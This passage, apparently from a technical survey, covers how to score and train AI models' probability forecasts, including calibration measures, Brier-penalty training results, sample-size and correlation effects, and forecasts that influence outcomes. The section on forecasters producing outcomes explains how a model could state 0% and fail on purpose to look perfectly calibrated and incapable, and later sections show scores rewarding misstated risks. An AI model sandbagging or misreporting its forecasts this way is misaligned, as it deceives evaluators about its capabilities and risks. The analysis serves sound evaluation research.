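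Setting a pass mark on a proper score doesn't avoid the problem. A Brier score of 0.16 on tasks with a base rate of 20% is excellent if nothing distinguishes one task from another, but poor if better information could have brought it down to 0.07. To set the pass mark, an evaluator would have to know in advance how predictable the tasks are. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot certify a single forecaster on its own.

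### Comparing and correcting forecasters

Comparing forecasters can expose an ignorant one because a forecaster usually doesn't know what a rival will state. Feinberg and Stewart showed in 2008 that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass a cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's calibration among the cases where the others made particular forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed the same year that a simple comparison can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. But both results require at least one informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if a test must pass anyone who knows the truth, several ignorant forecasters can each pass it without coordinating.

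An evaluator can also use a forecaster's limited computing power to make a test hard to cheat. Fortnow and Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. Checking the factors is easy, but a forecaster must predict them to pass, which is thought to be much harder.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by the Brier score, and also ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. Ordinary recalibration does this in hindsight. Their method does it as the forecasts arrive, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated that same number. They call this calibeating, because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the size of their calibration error. In the long run, the new Brier score equals the old one minus its reliability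 term, so the forecaster's resolution is preserved. After t forecasts using N different probabilities, the new score is above that target by at most

(N/t) × (1 + ln(t/N)).

This holds for any outcomes in any order. For the biased forecaster from the earlier example, who stated 95% for easy tasks and 20% for hard ones, the bound after 1,000 tasks is 0.014. The Brier score therefore falls from 0.0925 to at most 0.084, and eventually approaches 0.07. After 100 tasks the bound is 0.098, much larger than the reliability term of 0.0225, so improvement is not guaranteed. The bound is also 0.098 for a forecaster who uses 20 different probabilities on 1,000 tasks.

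*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether these guarantees depend on the Brier score. Calibration carries over to every bounded proper score, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. Calibeating may not carry over, because which of two forecasters' groupings is more informative can depend on the score. It does carry over if the method groups cases by the old and new forecasts together.

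### Measures that reward misreporting

These procedures don't transfer directly to language models, because a model answering a batch of test questions doesn't see the outcome after each answer. Training can provide that feedback instead. If a developer used outcomes from similar questions to reward a model for low ECE, the model could bring its ECE close to zero by always stating the base rate. That strategy would have zero skill under a proper score.

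In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) study such incentives for forecasts made one at a time. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty by stating them. Their example uses questions in blocks of three, where the first outcome is a coin flip, the second is always "no" and the third is always "yes". An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%. With 300 questions, chance variation in the coin flips gives this forecaster an ECE of about 0.013 on average.

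A strategic forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly zero. After a coin flip that comes up "yes", they state 50% for the question that is certain to be "no", and after a "no", they state 50% for the question that is certain to be "yes". Each block then has one "yes" and one "no" among the forecasts of 50%, so the calibration is perfect. Their Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

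Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the calibration measures they examined were far from truthful. Proper scores are truthful, but they don't measure calibration alone, since even a forecaster who correctly gives every fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads has a Brier score of 0.25. The measure Haghtalab and colleagues designed calculates calibration error on a random subset of the questions, so a forecaster can't tell which earlier errors to cancel. Honesty is then optimal up to a constant factor. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that no reasonable calibration measure can be exactly truthful when forecasts come one at a time. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds a different incentive to misreport in U-calibration, a measure based on the losses of people who act on the forecasts. Under U-calibration, forecasters can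 gain by hedging against future uncertainty, whereas the strategy in the example corrects past errors.

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful when a forecaster answers all the questions before seeing any outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* does this by splitting the forecasts into two groups at a random boundary. It adds up the differences between stated probabilities and outcomes in each group and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of questions, and averages over all boundaries. Unlike ECE, this measure doesn't penalize an honest forecaster for using many different probabilities, because chance errors add the same expected amount to the squared totals however the forecasts are grouped.

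A truthful calibration measure still gives forecasters little reward for having information. In the 1,000-task example, with exactly 200 easy tasks, the base-rate and ideal forecasters both have an expected error of 0.00007 on this measure. If the number of easy tasks varies at random, the base-rate forecaster's expected error rises to 0.00016, which is still almost zero. The measure removes the incentive to hide information, but evaluators still need a proper score to measure how much a forecaster knows.

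### Training with a scoring rule

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with a proper score. In standard reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They had the model state a confidence q as well, and subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = z − (q − z)²,

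where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, changing the outcome to suit the forecast. The logarithmic score has this problem even with the first term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would get 0.

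Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They also tested it on six other question sets.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
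| Other sets, before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Other sets, reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other sets, reward with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness scored about the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated its calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from removing overconfidence, since stating the model's accuracy of 62.1% for every answer would have scored 0.235. The model trained with the penalty had a Brier score about 11% lower than that, where lower is better. Some of this advantage may come from an easy clue, because Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

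AUROC hardly fell on the other question sets, but ECE rose to 0.21. The model had learned something general about which of its answers were likely to be right, but not how often it would be right on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

Wang and colleagues explain why such training may teach less than the reward allows. Before training, the three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their responses, and their wrong answers also had mostly high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model actually states. If the model states value i with probability π_i, the expected reward for that value is u_i and the average reward is J, then the training signal for that value is

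π_i × (u_i − J).

If a model states 20% confidence once in 1,000 responses, the signal for 20% is at most 0.001, even if 20% is the right confidence. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few high confidence values. It still learned something, since its AUROC on eight sets of mathematics problems averaged 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training.

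To fix this, they first teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 40% of the responses to a question are right, a right response gets a target of 70% and a wrong one gets 20%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, but train it to imitate the reasoning only in right responses.

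On eight sets of general questions unlike the training problems, this preparation alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Reinforcement learning after the preparation gave better results than either step alone, with an ECE of 0.18, an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.23. Always stating the model's overall accuracy of 46% as the confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and stating its accuracy on each set instead might have scored below 0.23.

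### When the base rate is knowledge

The theorems that make calibration look easy apply to a forecaster who sees outcomes. A model that hasn't been trained on outcomes from a class of questions can't learn the base rate for that class this way. If its average stated probability is right, and not just by luck, the model has some information about how hard those questions are for it. The small Qwen models' results showed that this information can be more useful than the ability to tell individual cases apart.

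Models' overconfidence on hard exams and coding tasks suggests that they mostly lack this knowledge without special training. Even after training with the Brier penalty, Wang and colleagues' model was 39.1% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Their preparation step also raised the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight general question sets from 0.51 to 0.73.

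Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration should become a primary target for both evaluating and training language models, but they consider expected calibration error (ECE) increasingly inadequate for this purpose. A calibration test can still measure a model's knowledge if the questions come from several unfamiliar classes with very different base rates. An evaluator could withhold the outcomes from the developer and compare the model's average stated probability with its success rate in each class. A model that gave the same probability for every question would fail, because that probability could not match the success rates of all the classes.

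## What fails when the questions are few, linked or changing?

Most of the measures described so far are averages over many questions. Two theorems by Gneiting and colleagues give conditions under which an evaluator can rely on such averages. Under these conditions, a forecaster's PIT histogram becomes flat in the long run if and only if the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated. The average forecast also matches the observed outcomes in the long run if and only if the forecaster is marginally calibrated.

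Both theorems describe what happens as the number of forecasts grows without limit. They also assume that outcomes far apart in the sequence are almost unrelated, a property called mixing. Take any event A that depends only on the rounds up to some point, and any event B that depends only on rounds at least n later. The version of mixing that Gneiting and colleagues use requires

|P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| ≤ f(n) × P(A)P(B),

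where f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Marginal calibration also needs a stable long-run distribution of outcomes, which Gneiting and colleagues compare to a stable climate. Without one, even a perfect forecaster is not marginally calibrated. For example, if the outcome in round t follows N(t, 1) and the forecaster states exactly that distribution, the averages keep rising and never reach a limit.

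A weather service with decades of daily forecasts nearly meets these conditions, but an evaluator with a few hundred questions about a model that will soon be replaced may not meet any.

### Too few questions

Dangerous events are rare, so a test may not contain any. If an event has probability p on each of n independent questions, the chance of seeing no event is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator can exclude a rate of p with 95% confidence once this chance falls below 5%.

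| Rate to exclude | Questions needed, with no event |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a model states a 0.1% chance of success for each of 300 tasks and fails them all, the result fits its forecasts, but it doesn't exclude a true rate of 0.9%. A single success would raise the number of tasks needed to exclude a true rate of 1% from 299 to 473.

Discrimination is even harder to measure, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of events. The flagging forecaster in the earlier example had an AUROC of 0.85 on 10,000 tasks, of which the model completed 100. A random sample of 300 of those tasks would contain about three successes. With exactly three, the AUROC would be about 0.95 if the forecaster had flagged all of them (a probability of about 51%), 0.79 if it had flagged two (about 38%) and 0.62 if it had flagged one (about 10%).

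Small samples also make a well-calibrated forecaster's ECE too high on average. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 200 questions, stating each of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 20 of them. Of the 20 events given 45%, nine should happen on average, but the actual number will usually be a little higher or lower. In a bin of m questions with probability p, the average gap due to chance is about

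0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m),

or 9 percentage points in this case. These gaps don't cancel in the ECE, which averages about 0.07 although the forecaster's true calibration error is zero. With 2,000 questions the average would be about 0.02, and with 20,000 it would be 0.007. Confidence Bench, described earlier, also has 200 questions, so the ECE of about 0.07 for its best-calibrated models may be partly due to chance.

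Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias in simulations based on image classifiers, and it was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. When they chose among three methods for each of ten classifiers, they found the best one for only three classifiers using ordinary ECE, but for seven using a less biased version. This version puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and adds bins for as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. An older correction, which estimates the chance error in each bin and subtracts it, worked better for perfectly calibrated models.

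*V-ECE* (2026) fits a recalibration function on one set of questions and measures how much it helps on another. A poorly fitted function can only lower this estimate, so the estimate's errors tend to make a model look better calibrated than it is. To check an ordinary ECE, evaluators can also assume the model's probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes from them thousands of times, and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as high as the real one.

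Repeating each question helps less than adding new ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two attempts per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four attempts reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

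Comparing forecasters on a small set of questions can be misleading. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists the probabilities that several forecasters gave the Washington Nationals in each of the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. Always stating 50% gives a Brier score of 0.250, where lower is better. An imaginary Nationals fan scores 0.274, the betting odds 0.295 and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight 0.302. It would be absurd to conclude that the fan is a better forecaster than the betting odds or FiveThirtyEight. The paper also compares the odds with FiveThirtyEight over 25,165 games. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games.

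Evaluators can compare forecasters more precisely on a limited set of questions by giving them all the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. This removes some of the noise, because a question that is hard for one forecaster is often hard for the others. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The paired method typically needed less than half the questions required by a standard formula that treats the two models' results as independent.

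### Linked outcomes

Suppose 100 hazardous tasks all depend on one skill, and there is a 20% chance that a new model has it. With the skill, the model completes 56% of the tasks, and without it 11%. The best forecast for someone who doesn't know whether the model has the skill is therefore 20% on each task. But the model will complete either about 11 tasks or about 56, so this forecast will have an ECE of about 0.09 or 0.36.

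The correlation between any two outcomes in this example is about 0.2. When every pair among n questions has correlation ρ, the average is only as precise as it would be with

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. For 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 5. Adding more questions barely helps, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 5. The mixing condition fails here because the last task is as closely related to the first as the second is.

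In most tests, the links are within groups of questions. If every group has m questions, with correlation ρ within groups and none between them, the formula becomes n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Miller measured the effect on Anthropic models' scores. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the links made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions were equivalent to only about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, and the questions were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. These figures are for ordinary test scores, but the same formula applies to the Brier score if ρ is the correlation between the squared errors.

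Links between questions can also make a ranking unreliable. Kotawala took the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and checked whether the test was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting each observed gap between neighbours in the ranking. The test was too small for four of the nine gaps when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and for six when the analysis allowed for links within subjects.

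To allow for such links, evaluators can resample whole groups of questions instead of single questions:

1. Before the test, sort the questions into groups that share a skill, a text or a piece of software.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
3. Calculate the score on the questions in those groups.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the spread of the scores.

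When Kotawala resampled the subjects this way, five or six of the nine gaps failed in 99.9% of the resamples.

Evaluators can also use a mixed-effects model, which estimates one correlation for all the groups, whereas Miller's formula takes the links in each group directly from the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing the two, because a difference between them can show that questions are more closely linked in some groups than in others.

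Neither method can detect a skill that affects every group, because a single model either has the skill or lacks it. Paired comparisons don't solve this either. Suppose a second forecaster states 30% for each of the 100 tasks. The forecaster who states 20% is better in the long run, but if the model has the skill, the one who states 30% will almost certainly score better. Adding more tasks of the same kind won't change that. To find out which forecaster is better, an evaluator has to test several models that acquire skills independently and count each model as roughly one observation.

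### Changing base rates

Suppose one release of a model completes 10% of a set of tasks and the next completes 40%. A forecaster who still states the old base rate of 10% for each task gets a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.33 on the new release. A forecast of 40% would score 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point error. The old forecast was perfectly calibrated on the earlier release, so nothing in those results would have revealed the problem.

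Base rates on AI tasks can change this quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. This is the model's time horizon, and task length is the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If each doubling also doubled the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks, the success rate would rise from 10% to 40% in about nine months.

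A forecaster could try to predict the change instead of relying on the old rate. The speed of the trend seems easier to measure than its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

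Even forecasters who expect rapid change can predict too little of it. In January 2026, the best time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the new estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

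METR has since introduced harder tasks, on which Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This figure doesn't show whether Cotra's forecast was too low, because it comes from different tasks. Evaluators who replace a test can keep the results comparable by also running some older models on the new one.

When base rates change, evaluators should score each release separately. Gneiting and colleagues similarly scored their wind forecasts month by month. The best method beat the standard time-series model in all seven months. If the two were equally good and the months independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. An evaluator could use the same test to compare two forecasters across seven releases, although successive releases of one model may share too much to count as independent.

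Some methods can compare forecasters even when the base rate keeps changing. Choe and Ramdas's method gives a range for one forecaster's average advantage so far and updates it after every outcome. It doesn't require the process behind the outcomes to be stable, as Diebold and Mariano's classic 1995 test does, or to meet a mixing condition, as a later test by Giacomini and White does. The range stays valid even if the evaluator checks it constantly and stops whenever the result looks convincing. The main version works only for bounded scores, which include the Brier score but not the logarithmic score. The method measures only past advantage, so a forecaster who did well with earlier releases may do badly with the next one.

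### Who chooses the questions?

When evaluators choose the questions for a test of an AI model, their choice affects the base rate, resolution, AUROC and skill. People who check weather forecasts have no such effect on how often it rains in a city.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary islands, one usually warm and one usually cold, where nobody can predict the weather from day to day. Suppose the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A forecaster who always states the local base rate has no skill on either island. But if an evaluator pools equal numbers of days from both, the overall base rate is 50%, and the forecaster appears to have a Brier skill of 46% and an AUROC of 0.84. The apparent skill increases with the difference between the islands. Pooling also makes good and mediocre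 forecasters look more alike, because both get credit for knowing which island is warmer.

Easy questions have the same effect in safety tests. In Gondil's refusal study, the models refused 0.3% of the "borderline" requests and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones, of which there were half as many. A forecaster who knew only the labels and stated each group's refusal rate would have a skill of 46% across the two groups, even though it couldn't tell apart requests within the same group. Adding more requests that every model answers could make a forecaster look even better.

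Hamill and Juras recommend calculating skill separately for each group and averaging the results, weighted by the number of cases. In the island example, this correctly gives a skill of zero. For an AI test, the method is right only if the groups are obvious in advance. If they aren't, a model that recognises which questions belong to the easier group provides useful information, and the pooled score rightly rewards it.

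Evaluators can register the full set of questions, the groups, their weights and the main score before testing to prevent people from choosing questions to suit a model. Registration doesn't make the mix of questions realistic, but evaluators can also publish results for each group so that readers can reweight them to match the requests or tasks they expect in practice.

### Forecasts of a single event

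Some important questions resolve only once, such as whether a particular model will escape its test environment this year. A proper score still rewards honesty on such a question, because stating one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty on each forecast separately. This assumes that the forecaster wants a good score, since one who only wants to beat a rival may do better by exaggerating.

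A single outcome is almost no evidence about calibration. If a model states 10%, the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%, and both can happen to a calibrated forecaster. One outcome is also a poor basis for ranking forecasters. Suppose the true probability is 30%, and one forecaster states 30% while another states 10%. There is a 70% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case the worse forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.01 against 0.09. By the standard that Kotawala used for rankings, an evaluator would need about 165 independent questions like this one to detect the difference. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* accordingly treats scores as meaningful only over multiple forecasts and outcomes.

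Evaluators can pool many different one-off questions, but they have to decide which ones belong together, and that choice also affects the base rate. Suppose someone asks whether the next release will complete a certain hazardous task. Earlier models may have completed 2% of tasks in that field and 60% of tasks that take people equally long. Either figure could correctly be used as the base-rate forecast. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. If a model states 30% and the release fails the task, the model's Brier score is 75% lower than that of the 60% forecast (a skill of 75%) but 225 times that of the 2% forecast. A narrower class may be more relevant, but it contains fewer past cases.

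A model's success on some questions can be a weak guide to its success on similar-looking ones. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had language models predict facts about people and things in 316 tasks, several from each of 31 datasets in areas such as medicine and finance. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUROC. Within some datasets, the model did worse than guessing on one task and scored an AUROC above 0.9 on another. Part of this variation arose because some facts are harder to predict than others. When Ren and colleagues measured performance relative to a conventional model trained on the data, differences between datasets explained 53% of the variation. Evaluators who want to know how reliable a model's forecasts are on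 one kind of task should therefore test it on that kind of task.

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, which is to judge forecasts only by comparing them with the outcomes, regardless of how the forecaster produced them. This avoids part of the reference-class problem, because nobody has to decide the true probability or the right reference class. Forecasters can use whatever classes they like, and their scores will show who chose well. But the principle helps little when there is only one outcome, since a careful forecast of 5% and a lucky guess of 5% get the same score. To distinguish them, an evaluator must look at the reasoning behind the forecasts, which the principle excludes.

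Leonard Smith, a statistician who studies weather and climate forecasts, distinguishes two kinds of forecasting problem that need different methods. In *Distinguishing uncertainty, diversity and insight*, Smith (2012) calls a problem "weather-like" if there is a large archive of past forecasts and outcomes, the past is a good guide to what is likely, and a model stays in use much longer than its forecasts take to resolve. In a "climate-like" problem, the archive is small or empty, the past may not be a good guide, and the model goes out of use before its forecasts resolve, as with a climate model that would take 50 years to check (Smith, 2014).

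Smith considers this distinction useful outside the Earth sciences, and it fits AI forecasts well. Whether a model will solve a coding task today is a weather-like question, because an evaluator can collect thousands of similar cases in a short time. Whether AI systems will cause a certain kind of disaster by 2035 is a climate-like question. AI models are replaced so quickly that even a one-year forecast can be climate-like. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By the time one-year forecasts resolve, evaluators may have learned how good an old model was without learning whether to trust its replacement.

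Smith also warns that the spread of a set of simulations may not match the real uncertainty. The same applies to repeated forecasts from a language model. If 50 answers all fall between 4% and 6%, the model is consistent, but all 50 may share the same mistake.

For climate-like questions, evaluators can ask the model to forecast earlier steps that will resolve within weeks or months. To test a forecast about 2035, they might ask which tasks the next release will complete, or how many incidents of a certain type companies will report next quarter. Repeated failure on these questions would be good reason to doubt the model's long-range forecasts. Success would be weaker evidence that those forecasts are reliable, because the outcome in 2035 may depend on developments that have not yet begun.

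## What fails when the forecast affects the outcome, or the outcome is never seen?

Gneiting and colleagues model forecasting as a game in which the forecast does not affect the outcome. The theory of scoring rules began with the same assumption, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. In that paper, neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast can influence the event. This is reasonable for rain, but not for a model that predicts its own behaviour or for a warning that people act on. Scoring also requires someone to observe the outcome, which will never happen for some catastrophes and disputed thresholds.

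### When the forecaster produces the outcome

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task if it tries. If it states 80% and tries, its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If it states 0% and then fails on purpose, it scores a perfect 0. A model that did this throughout a test would look perfectly calibrated and as sharp as possible, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it couldn't do the tasks.

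Every strictly proper score has this weakness. Let q be the chance of success, which the model can change by trying more or less hard. For any given stated probability, the expected penalty is

q × (penalty if it succeeds) + (1 − q) × (penalty if it fails),

which is a straight line when plotted against q. An honest forecaster gets the lowest of these lines at each q. Together, the lowest points form a dome, and a dome is lowest at one of its ends. A model that can choose q from a range therefore gets its best score at one end of the range, where the outcome is more predictable. For the Brier score, the dome is q(1 − q), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A model with an 80% chance of success gains by underperforming if it can push that chance below 20%, and it can usually reach 0% by giving up.

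People face similar incentives. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully could encourage sabotage. They identify which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding such actions.

One solution is to add a bonus k for success, as Damani and colleagues did in training. An honest model's expected reward for trying is then kq − q(1 − q), compared with 0 for deliberate failure, so trying earns a higher expected reward whenever k is greater than 1 − q. Any bonus above 0.2 is enough for the model with an 80% chance of success, and their bonus of 1 is always enough. But if the tasks are hazardous, training with this bonus would teach the model to complete them.

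A forecaster may also act to match their own forecast without meaning to deceive anyone. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a worker who predicts whether they will take a photo tomorrow by day or at night. The chance of sun is 70%, cloud 20% and rain 10%. Taking the photo by day is worth 10 to the worker in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, while taking it at night is worth 0, 5 and 8.

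If the worker also earns up to 5 for an accurate prediction, under a strictly proper rule called the spherical score, the best plan is to state a 90% chance of working by day and to work by day when it is sunny or cloudy. If the maximum payment were above about 8.5, the best plan would be to state 100% and work by day even in the rain, giving up 8 to make the prediction come true. Oka and colleagues prove that the worker's best prediction always matches what they will do, but that following it can mean giving up other benefits worth as much as the maximum payment.

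Training a model to predict its success can also change its abilities directly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* tested this on six open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. The training labels came from the original model's five attempts at each question.

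Models trained to imitate only the labels kept on average 33.7% of their problem-solving ability in mathematics and 19.9% in science. On science questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched the original labels more closely as its ability declined, so it was learning to describe an ability it no longer had. Training models to imitate explanations as well as labels preserved 83% to 91% of their ability on average, and reinforcement learning preserved about 100%.

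An unchanged average could hide gains on some questions and losses on others, so the study retested individual questions after reinforcement learning in eight mathematics and coding settings. On average, 4.5% of the labels had changed, less than the 5.4% expected by chance if the same ability were measured again.

This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safe from deliberate failure, because the labels were fixed before training and a model couldn't get more reward by failing later. Fixed labels may also become outdated as the model changes. An evaluator could instead train a separate classifier to predict success, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged, but in the study such classifiers were less accurate than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

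The study found another case in which a correct average hid poor individual predictions. After learning from a stronger model's explanations, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, while always choosing to solve would have been right 81.8% of the time.

### When people act on the forecast

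Suppose a model correctly states a 30% risk of an incident if nothing changes. Staff respond by adding safeguards, which cut the risk to 3%. Over 1,000 such cases, about 30 incidents occur instead of 300, and the model's forecasts look ten times too high. Their expected Brier score is 0.27² + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.102, compared with 0.029 for a forecast of 3%. Training the model on these scores would teach it to understate risks. Yet *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an AI about future risks want its predictions to help keep those risks from happening.

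Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. If staff add the safeguards whenever the stated risk exceeds 10%, the actual risk is 3% when the forecast is above 10% and 30% otherwise. The best Brier score comes from stating just over 10%, enough to trigger the safeguards.

Discrimination can also fall when a forecast is useful. In the earlier example with 200 easy tasks and 800 hard ones, the ideal forecaster had an AUROC of 0.875. Suppose an evaluator uses the forecaster's predictions to guard the easy tasks, cutting the model's chance of completing each one from 80% to 4%. The model then completes about 48 dangerous tasks instead of 200, but the forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

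*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem in medicine. A hospital decides to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The patients with fast-growing tumours, who would benefit most, therefore lose it and die sooner. The model's AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

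They also prove, in a simplified model of treatment decisions, that if forecasts are calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using them, then either the forecasts changed no treatments or they changed only treatments that made no difference.

Their preferred test is a trial in which only randomly chosen groups of caregivers can see the forecasts. AI evaluators could do the same with teams that decide on safeguards, and compare the number of incidents. This would measure whether the forecasts help, rather than whether they are accurate.

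### How far will a forecaster stray from the truth?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster who knows how each forecast would affect the event and wants the best expected score. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster states p. The forecast is honest if f(p) = p, which they call a fixed point. The expected Brier score is

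(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes unpredictability. If the best forecast lies between 0 and 1, calculus gives its error as

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is how much the event's probability changes for a small change in the forecast. The error therefore depends on the forecaster's influence and on how far the forecast is from 50%.

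Suppose higher stated risks lead to more safeguards, so that the true risk is 30% minus half the stated probability. The honest forecast is 20%, because stating 20% makes the true risk 20%. But the forecaster gets a better expected Brier score by stating 27.5%, which lowers the true risk to about 16%. The score improves from 0.16 to 0.149, even though the forecast overstates the risk by about 11 percentage points.

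Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. Even when exactly one honest forecast exists, a dishonest one can score better. If f is a smooth function drawn at random, then under mild conditions no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is ever the best one. They also give a limit on the error:

error ≤ influence × steepness ÷ curvature.

Influence is the largest rate at which the forecast can change the true probability. Steepness and curvature describe how an honest forecaster's expected score varies with the probability of the event. For the Brier score on yes-or-no questions, the error is at most half the influence. For example, if a 10-point change in the forecast can move the true probability by at most 2 points, the influence is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.1, or 10 points.

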